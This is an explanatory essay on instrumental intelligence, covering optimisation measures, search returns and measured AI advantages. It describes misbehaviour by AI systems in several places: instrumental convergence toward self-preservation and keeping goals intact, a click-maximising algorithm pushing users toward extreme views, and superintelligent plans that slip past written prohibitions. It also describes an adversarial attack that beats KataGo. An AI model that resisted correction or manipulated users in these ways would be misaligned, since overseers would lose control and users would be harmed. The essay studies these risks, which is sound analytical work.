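# Instrumental intelligence: finding better means to goals, including means humans cannot yet understand

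## What is instrumental intelligence?

Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, whatever the goal is. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) use the term in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* for intelligence that serves a goal the agent already has. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a company, a robot, or even a thermostat. Economists and AI researchers have long studied much the same ability, mostly calling it rationality.

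A household that wants its house cooler in summer can open the windows at night, close the shutters by day, plant a tree on the sunny side and wait fifteen years, or run an air conditioner, a machine whose plans a medieval builder would have barely understood. Each of these is a means, that is, an action, plan, design or method that brings the goal closer. The means that the household can both think of and carry out make up its option set. People want a cool house in order to sleep, and they want to sleep in order to feel well, so the cool house is probably not the household's final goal. This chain of reasons stops at the final goal, which the household pursues for its own sake.

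A means is more effective if it achieves more of the goal or is more likely to achieve it, and more efficient if it uses less money, time or other resources. An air conditioner is more effective than shutters, since it holds the temperature the household sets and shutters take off only a few degrees. But shutters are cheap, and the air conditioner adds to the electricity bill every month. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a case where the more reliable plan takes more time. His flight leaves at 2:15 p.m., and the airport is forty-five minutes from his house. If he sets out at 11:30 that morning, he will probably catch it. If he sets out the day before, he will almost certainly catch it, but he will have to spend the night in the departure lounge. A plan to buy a house by winning the lottery is at the other extreme, since a ticket costs very little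 but the plan almost never works.

A traveller who can choose only when to leave can set off early to be surer of arriving on time, or set off later to save time at a greater risk of being late. A more intelligent traveller may find a means that is both faster and more reliable, such as a train that traffic jams can't delay. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that anyone considering a new technology must take into account not only its price but also what it takes to learn to use it and to fit it to whatever is already there.

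### The definitions of Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom takes intelligence to be "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Prediction is, for example, knowing how warm a bedroom will be at midnight if the shutters stay closed. Planning is putting steps into an order that works. Means-ends reasoning starts from the result the agent wants and works back to something it can do now. Russell finds this kind of reasoning in Aristotle, whose doctor takes healing as given, asks what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, and so on until he reaches a step he can take.

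Under Russell's own definition, a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. It doesn't have to reason. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims for longer stretches when it senses glucose rising and tumbles more when glucose falls, so its movements tend to bring it food. By Russell's definition, this is a very modest kind of intelligence.

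Both definitions concern likely success rather than actual success. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but whoever says yes to that note gets shot. A player who never spotted the pattern might say no and live, but the sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, given what he knew. In decision theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. By that rule, a 20 percent chance of $10 is worth $2, and a 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5. More intelligence should therefore bring better means on average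 over the situations an agent may meet, but it doesn't guarantee them in any single case.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized dozens of older definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this definition as an equation.

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

The agent, π, is defined as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. Reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a right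 guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an agent that learns will change its guess after some rounds.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ means summing over all the environments that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

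Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a longer formula fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns does well under these weights, while one that has mastered only a single task does badly, however hard the task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would collect nearly all the reward available in chess and very little anywhere else, so its score would be very low, below that of a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

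The equation ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They accept that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. The cost of the means, such as the electricity bill, matters only if the environment happens to give less reward for expensive solutions. The equation also leaves out the choice of goals. The environment's reward defines the goal, and the agent's score depends on how much reward it collects, not on whether that reward was worth collecting.

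Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. There is no general way to tell whether a shorter candidate would eventually produce the same result. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say the measure can be computed only asymptotically, which makes it awkward to turn into a practical test. The weights have drawn heavier criticism because they depend on the reference machine, the imaginary computer used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that this dependence makes the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter had co-invented it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments of 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A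 Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The informal definition still holds despite these objections, but they weaken the hope of a single neutral scale for comparing systems. Any claim that one real system is better than another at finding means is relative to a collection of tasks that someone chose.

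### General intelligence, wisdom, consciousness and power

General intelligence is partly a matter of breadth. An agent can have a great deal of instrumental intelligence in one domain and none in another. Deep Blue, for example, was superb at chess but could do nothing else. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that this unevenness makes a one-dimensional scale useless for machines, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the opposite is true of a chess program. For Müller and Cannon, a generally intelligent agent can also step back from a task and ask whether it is the right one, as an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning is not the point. Researchers disagree about whether a machine that was good enough at finding means would come to question its goals in this way.

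Wisdom concerns which goals are worth pursuing. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and observes only that the man could still plan flawlessly to have his pains fall on Tuesdays. Curiosity, benevolence and humility, which people tend to associate with great minds, are also separate from skill at finding means to goals.

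The definition leaves out consciousness for a different reason. Russell asks the reader to imagine inspecting a program's code and predicting that the program will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction, because the prediction rests on the code. Similarly, consciousness matters to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only to the extent that it measurably affects performance.

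Power, in Russell's sense, is the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want and do. It depends on position and resources as well as skill. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has few options. The algorithms that select social media posts are not very intelligent, yet they affect the whole world because they reach billions of people.

### Does Bostrom use one notion of intelligence or three?

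Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) made many of these ideas widely known. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In December 2018 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argued that the book switches between three notions of intelligence. The first is all-round ability, the capacity to do most or all of the mental work that humans do. The second is a quantity on a single scale, like IQ. The third is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is instrumental intelligence. According to the post, no one notion supports every step of Bostrom's argument. It rates the steps as follows.

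| Outcome in Bostrom's argument | All-round ability | Single scale | Means-ends skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Mastery of research, persuasion, hacking and the like | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

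The ratings are one writer's judgements, as the post admits. A commenter replied that self-improvement does not need a single scale, because an AI could improve along several dimensions at once. The rating most open to doubt is the "highly unlikely" for mastering research and persuasion through means-ends skill. The critic treats planning as one narrow talent among many, whereas Russell treats perceiving, learning and inventing as contributions to successful action. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent scores well only by reaching goals in many kinds of surroundings. An agent that did so among people would have to predict them and, presumably, talk to them. So means-ends skill can be broad. But the critic is right that brilliance at planning in one domain is poor evidence of competence in another, and that an argument should use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout.

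### Two claims, and why they matter for AI risk

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the claims that more instrumental intelligence yields more effective and efficient means, and that some of those means are beyond present human understanding. "Beyond understanding" can describe a trick that nobody had thought of but anybody can follow once they see it, a method that works although no one can say why, or a method that no human could ever grasp. Evidence that AI can find the first kind does not establish that it can find the third.

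Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be extraordinarily good at finding means and value only calculating the decimals of pi. The claims are more alarming if the thesis is right, because intelligence would not bring good goals with it.

Such a machine could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because these help achieve almost any goal. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

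If people give a machine a faulty goal, a more skilled machine will get closer to achieving it. Russell's example is a social media algorithm whose objective is to get clicks. The obvious way to do this is to show people what they like. Russell says it is more effective to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Because people with extreme political views are more predictable, he says, the algorithm nudges users toward such views.

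The first claim also matters for hopes about AI, even without the second. Russell estimates that general-purpose AI could raise world output from about $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year just by using existing technology more effectively and at greater scale. People could understand every step of that process. The second claim matters mostly for oversight. People can forbid the harmful means they think of and reject the ones they recognise, but Bostrom expects a superintelligence to devise clever and counterintuitive plans, possibly using undiscovered physical phenomena, and a list of prohibitions written in advance would not cover those plans.

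## Why would greater intelligence find better means?

Suppose a household cools its bedroom with windows and shutters, then learns that wet sheets hung in the doorway cool the air as they dry. Its best option is now at least as good as before, because it can ignore the sheets and keep using the windows and shutters. In general, if a larger set contains every option in a smaller one, the best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller. This holds for any goal, and it is the simplest reason to expect better means from an agent that can conceive of more of them.

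The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish much. The sheets may turn out to be useless, and then the household has gained nothing. The argument also assumes that the household picks the best option on its list, that thinking the options over takes no time or effort, and that adding an option doesn't change the value of the others. The last assumption can fail in bargaining. If a union forbids its negotiator to accept a raise below 5 percent, the employer may offer 5 percent, even though it would have offered only 3 percent to a negotiator who was free to accept that.

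### Searching, predicting and learning

An agent can find better means by considering more options, by predicting their results more accurately, or by learning facts that create new options. A house with four windows and eight shutters, each either open or closed, has 4,096 possible settings, and most households probably try a dozen. A more patient household would try more, and one that understood how air moves through the building could go straight to a good setting. But neither would arrive at an air conditioner by adjusting windows and shutters. Inventing one required learning that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates and gives it off again when a compressor helps turn the vapour back into liquid.

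Learning such a fact differs in kind from searching and predicting, because it changes which options there are to search. A slower rival could work through the same 4,096 settings, and after a night in the bedroom he would probably agree about which was best. A rival who knows nothing about evaporation and compression can't even list the options that depend on them, and he may not recognise one when he sees it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on a website about AI safety, compares him to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. That person would also have had no good way to estimate how cool a house could get. The distinction isn't sharp, because one fact can both improve predictions and reveal new options. Knowing that hot air rises improves predictions about windows, and it also suggests building a chimney.

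The model in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates how much a new fact can add. It treats each idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each ingredient on a list. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and each further ingredient doubles the number, so thirty give about a billion. Most of these recipes are worthless. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are surely like chicken ice cream. New ingredients are therefore most useful to an agent that can predict which recipes not to try.

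### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, proposed a measure of how well an agent gets what it wants. It is based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. The measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

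optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If the household finds the best of its 4,096 settings, the share of settings at least that good is 1 in 4,096, and the optimisation power is 12 bits. If it settles for the fourth best, the share is 1 in 1,024 and the power is 10 bits. A share of one in a million gives about 20 bits. Each halving of the share adds one bit.

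The answer depends on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each one was to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, makes this explicit by assuming a default distribution, which can represent what one would expect if the agent did nothing. The default could be flipping shutters at random, or it could be what the neighbours usually do, in which case closing the shutters on a hot day earns almost no bits. Yudkowsky notes that people judge machines in a similar way, giving little credit for a solution that is obvious to a person, even if a chimpanzee would never find it.

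Some readers objected that the measure doesn't count the number of attempts. An agent that tests a million settings and keeps the best one scores about the same 20 bits as an agent that chooses that setting without testing the others. Yudkowsky defines intelligence separately from the bits, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By that definition, the agent that needed a million tests is less intelligent.

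Bits also help show why a single fact can matter so much. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) concluded that there is no upper limit to how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can make possible. For example, if an electrician must know which of two wires is live before connecting a machine, that one bit lets the electrician use everything the machine can do.

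### How much does more search pay?

Optimisation power measures an option's rank, not its value. The best option in a million scores 20 bits whether it is slightly better than the runner-up or a thousand times better. Suppose an agent examines options at random, knows the true value of each, and keeps the best. Jones shows that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1 in K for any continuous distribution of values. The distribution does affect how much better each new best option is.

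If values follow a bell curve, extra draws soon add very little to the expected best. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected best of n draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. The double logarithm makes this grow extremely slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares this kind of approximation with exact methods and puts the expected best of ten billion draws at only about 6.45 standard deviations above the mean.

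The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so very large values are rare but not negligibly rare. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x². One option in a hundred is worth more than 10, and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100. The expected best of K draws is close to the square root of πK.

| Options examined | Approximate bits | Expected best, bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best, Pareto |
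|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 7 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.24 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.86 | 1,772 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 33 | 6.45 | 177,000 |

If designs for insulating a house save $100 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20, the best of 1,000 designs would save about $165 and the best of a million about $197. Examining another 999,000 designs therefore gains about $32 a year. In the Pareto case, the same extra work makes the best option about 32 times as valuable. Rare, very high values raise the Pareto averages, so a typical search does somewhat worse, but the median best option still rises about 32-fold, from about 38 with 1,000 options to 1,200 with a million.

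So how much more search helps depends on how good and bad means are distributed in a domain. In some domains it doesn't help at all. For example, no amount of search can improve on perfect play in tic-tac-toe. Arbital also describes a single peak on a perfectly flat plain, where no option gives any hint of where the good one is. An advanced agent might therefore do no better than a person at guessing a long random password.

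Jones asked which kind of distribution fits technology as a whole. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, ideas come from a Pareto distribution, so each improvement is large on average and a constant number of them a year is enough for steady economic growth. That seemed to fit the United States, where inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. If the distribution instead has a thin tail, like a bell curve, each improvement is small and steady growth takes more and more of them. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 patents a year, about half of them to foreign inventors. Patent law had changed in the meantime, so Jones also looked at a count of breakthrough patents, which rose more than 20-fold over the century. He concludes that thin tails fit better, and that growth continues because the number of possible recipes increases extremely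 fast as ingredients accumulate.

If that is right, then in most of technology, trying more combinations of what is already known yields little, and learning new facts yields much more. For example, if the value of recipes follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes and raises the expected value of the best one by about the same amount. But somebody has to sort through all those recipes. Jones points to chess grandmasters, who discard most lines of play at a glance and often find the move that a computer picks after searching billions of positions. Modeling search as random draws therefore understates what intelligence can do, because an agent that predicts well can find a one-in-a-million option without examining a million options.

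### The optimizer's curse

Real agents rarely know an option's true value before they try it, so they choose by estimates. Searching harder then also turns up larger errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the agent's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero.

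In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 worthless options, the highest estimate averages 2.04, and with a million it averages 4.86. These are the same expected maximums of the bell curve as before, but here the entire apparent gain comes from errors in the estimates.

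The curse weakens when some options really are better than others. When each of three options is one standard deviation better than the next, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally published this overestimate as 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they later corrected (2007). When the gaps are three standard deviations wide, the agent picks the best one 98 percent of the time and the overestimate almost disappears.

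Now suppose the true values follow a bell curve and the errors are as large as the differences between the options. The best-looking of 1,000 options will have an estimate about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean and a true value about 2.3 above it. For a million options, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. More search still helps, but it gains only about 70 percent of what it would with perfect estimates, and the gap between the estimate and the true value grows. But if the errors have a heavy tail and the true values don't, the best-looking option in a very large set almost certainly has a huge error, and extra search gains next to nothing.

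In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and doesn't mean that the agent has decided badly. That is true if all the estimates are equally reliable, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. If some are much less reliable than others, the agent may also choose the wrong option. Suppose that options are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar shutter design has an estimate of 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and an untested device has an estimate of 4 with a typical error of 3. The device looks twice as good, but its estimate is so unreliable that its expected value is only 0.4, compared with 1.6 for the shutters.

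Those corrected figures come from Bayesian statistics, the remedy Smith and Winkler recommend. The agent moves each estimate towards what is normal for options of that type, and moves less reliable estimates further. The correction prevents the disappointment but can't recover information the agent lacked, so an agent that searches more also needs to predict better to get the full benefit of the extra searching.

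### Instrumental efficiency

An agent might become so good at finding means that a particular observer could no longer improve on any of its choices. Yudkowsky calls such an agent instrumentally efficient relative to that observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines this as having a strategy that always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of for the same goal. The definition applies within a domain, and an agent can be efficient relative to an amateur but not to an expert.

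Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a 1985 chess program, which a strong amateur could beat, with one from 2015. A person watching the old program might notice that it moved its queen too often. An ordinary player watching the newer one can find no such habit. If it makes a move that looks bad to him, he should conclude that the move is better than it looks, or that the one he preferred has a flaw he missed.

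Yudkowsky uses the idea mainly to test predictions about superintelligence. Suppose someone predicts that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will trade peacefully with people, because trade yields many paperclips. If you can think of a plan that yields more, an efficient machine will not choose trade, unless your plan has a hidden flaw or trade has a hidden advantage. But it may not choose your plan either, because it may have found a better one.

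The closest everyday comparison is the stock market. Hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10 percent move in the price of a large company over the next month, because traders would already have acted on any public information that pointed to one. Companies' own decisions fall far short of this standard. A share price often jumps when a firm dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had recognised the mistake long before the firm corrected it. An agent that took its own highest estimates at face value would also fall short, because anyone who knew about the optimizer's curse could predict that its choices would tend to turn out worse than it estimated.

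One commenter on Arbital objected that very little depends on an AI being better than people in every way, because a system that beats people at some tasks and loses at others could already be valuable or dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the property is plausible given enough cognitive power, but conceded that people often assume more of it than their arguments require. Efficiency also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient relative to everyone, but a careful ten-year-old can draw every game against it.

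### Benthall's objection

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. In his model, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the system's resistance to being improved. He calls the effort optimisation power, using the term more loosely than Yudkowsky does, and calls the resistance recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant while a smarter system puts in more effort, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) replies that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system would presumably make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each of the rest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the greater difficulty cancels the greater effort, and intelligence grows linearly.

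Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people should study this task by task, and he begins with prediction because almost every plan depends on it. In his model, a predictor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible hypotheses, and updates it as data come in. It can improve by calculating the update more accurately or faster, by starting from a better prior, or by getting better data. But accuracy can't improve once the calculation is exact, and the hardware limits the speed. The predictor can't use data to improve its prior, because the prior is by definition set before any data come in. Only data have no upper bound, but the predictor has to get more of them through observation rather than thought, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings.

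The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). He argues, among other things, that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A forum summary of the paper cites drug and agricultural research, where returns on spending have fallen rapidly.

The best reply to Benthall came in the comments on his own forum post, also called *Don't Fear the Reaper*. One commenter wrote that Benthall had shown that improvement must eventually stop, which hardly anyone disputes, but that a ceiling far above the human level makes little difference to people. The important question is how much room for improvement there is just above that level. Another commenter argued that Benthall's model leaves out much of the skill in prediction, which lies in finding good approximations when memory and data are scarce, and that a system can learn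 better starting assumptions from experience. To rule out an intelligence explosion, recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence within the relevant range. Benthall gave little evidence that it does, and he himself called the argument "not decisive".

The reply is convincing about algorithms, but Benthall's point about data is harder to answer, and it applies to finding means in general as well as to self-improvement. A brilliant chemist who is not allowed to run experiments will soon stop discovering useful compounds, however many she can imagine. The second commenter agreed that strictly limiting an AI's access to data would probably slow it down, but said that an AI with an internet connection would already have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time.

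## How much better have AI's means been so far?

We can't predict from theory how far ahead of people a better searcher or predictor will get, because that depends on how good and bad means are distributed in each field. By December 2026, researchers had measured AI systems' lead over people in several fields, and it varied enormously. In text conversations about politics, chatbots moved people's opinions about one and a half times as far as champion debaters did. In integer multiplication, the first AI algorithm to beat the best human one would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴ of the work, even on numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe.

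The measurements come in different units, such as games won, steps saved and opinions changed, so there is no common scale for comparing fields. The results also depend on which people the AI competes against. Beating internet volunteers is little evidence that an AI's means are better than the best ones people have.

### Computation and playing strength

Board games are the easiest case to measure, because the rules fix the goal. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method from the AI company DeepMind in which a program improves only by playing against itself. He varied the networks' size and training time, then had them play one another, with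 1,024 games between each pair.

Andy Jones rated the networks with Elo, the chess system in which the gap between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 points, enough to win roughly 19 games in 20 against the weaker version. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won, which is how blind search works in the economist Jones's model. Andy Jones says this similarity may be a coincidence. He also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during the game.

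The best networks matched MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so more computation could not improve their play any further. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar relationship in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. But these ratings come from games between programs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines may keep getting stronger over many orders of magnitude of computation, although engines past a certain strength can already beat any human. Gains beyond that strength don't help someone who only wants to beat people.

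### What Go programs revealed about human play

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, a game people had studied for many centuries. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues evaluated 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they ran 10,000 simulations with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, and compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after KataGo's choice.

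The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after the programs arrived. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points.

The professionals evidently learned something general from the programs rather than just memorising their moves. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of openings were historically new by move 21, so players could hardly have been repeating memorised sequences. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line improved as well. People could therefore learn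 much of what AlphaGo and its successors found, even though it was new to them.

The study compares play before and after 2016, so other changes in the game may have contributed to the difference. It covers only the first 60 moves, and it measures the quality of play by KataGo's evaluations, which have a major weakness.

### How an amateur can beat a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This program leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the stones. The attack can work even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

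KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the results. An attacker retrained against the December 2023 version won 65 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from that attacker to the training, but another attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was now examining 65,536 positions per move. Both win rates were lower than against the original KataGo, so the training had probably made the attack harder, but it had not removed the weakness. A person can easily handle all the shapes involved correctly.

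KataGo was therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to an amateur, even within Go. An ordinary player who saw KataGo ignore a threatened ring of stones would have been right to call it a blunder. But a program found this weakness first, and the amateur learned the trick from it.

### Large discoveries, small savings

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Several were faster algorithms. Computer scientists describe an algorithm's speed by how its number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem. The best human method for multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n log n steps, where log n is roughly how many times one can halve n before reaching 1 (about 20 times for a million). Most experts thought no method could be faster.

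The table lists four problems. Most of the figures come from Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. The last column is calculated for n = 1 million, using the best later result where there is one. It counts steps, not the time each step takes.

| Problem | Best human algorithm | First AI result | Best later result | Speed-up at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two n-bit integers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.0015) | 0.5 percent |
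| Fourier transform of n samples | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | about n (log n)^0.5 | 4.5 times |
| Multiply two n × n matrices | n^2.371339 | n^2.371177 | n^2.25 | 5 times |
| Find three of n numbers that add up to zero | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.962 | 1.7 times |

The first AI algorithm for multiplying integers saves nothing measurable. Within a week, people had posted improvements online that made the reduction in the exponent about 10⁵² times larger, but the saving on million-bit numbers is still only half a percent.

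The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and phones and MRI scanners use it constantly. Here too, the October gain was tiny. On November 24, OpenAI proved that about n times the square root of log n steps are enough to transform n samples, and that no method can use substantially fewer. The proof applies to a standard model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that this could make the transform of a million samples at most four to five times faster. That estimate is optimistic because the model leaves out the time spent moving data and reading memory, which is most of the running time on real computers. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep the old method.

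The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson also knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected that people who came to understand the ideas behind those results would eventually find some.

Mathematicians measure progress differently, and by their measure the gains are huge. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026), one of the two inventors of the n log n method, dismisses the jokes about the tiny exponent. He and others had improved on the 1971 record by a total factor of log log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of log n, however small. For long enough numbers, the new saving therefore exceeds all the earlier ones combined, although nobody will ever multiply numbers that long.

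Matrix multiplication shows the same contrast. According to the records listed in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), people lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.376 to 2.371339 between 1990 and 2024. An AI-based optimizer from Google DeepMind lowered it by another 0.00016 in August 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a reduction more than twenty times as large as the one people made in those 34 years. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot go below 2.25.

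So the AI was far better than people at finding algorithms, but for someone who wants to multiply numbers, the algorithms it found are barely better than the old ones. It also didn't succeed every time. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 722 papers settled one problem, more than four in five problems led to nothing that OpenAI published.

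### Hurricane forecasts

A modest improvement in a forecast can be more valuable than a great theorem. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced a model that can give an extra day of warning before a tropical cyclone. A coastal town can use that day to evacuate people.

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of the 2026 season's storms better than every other publicly available model and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The figures come from a former branch chief of the center, who checked the forecasts against where the storms went. The model's lead over the official forecasts reached 30 percent at five days, but it did only about as well as they did at predicting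 storm strength. The center's forecasters look at computer models, including AI models, before they decide, so the model predicted tracks better than experts who already had good tools.

### Does AI persuade in ways that people don't know about?

An AI might persuade people through a psychological mechanism that nobody has discovered, or it might just use familiar ones better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that bear on this, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

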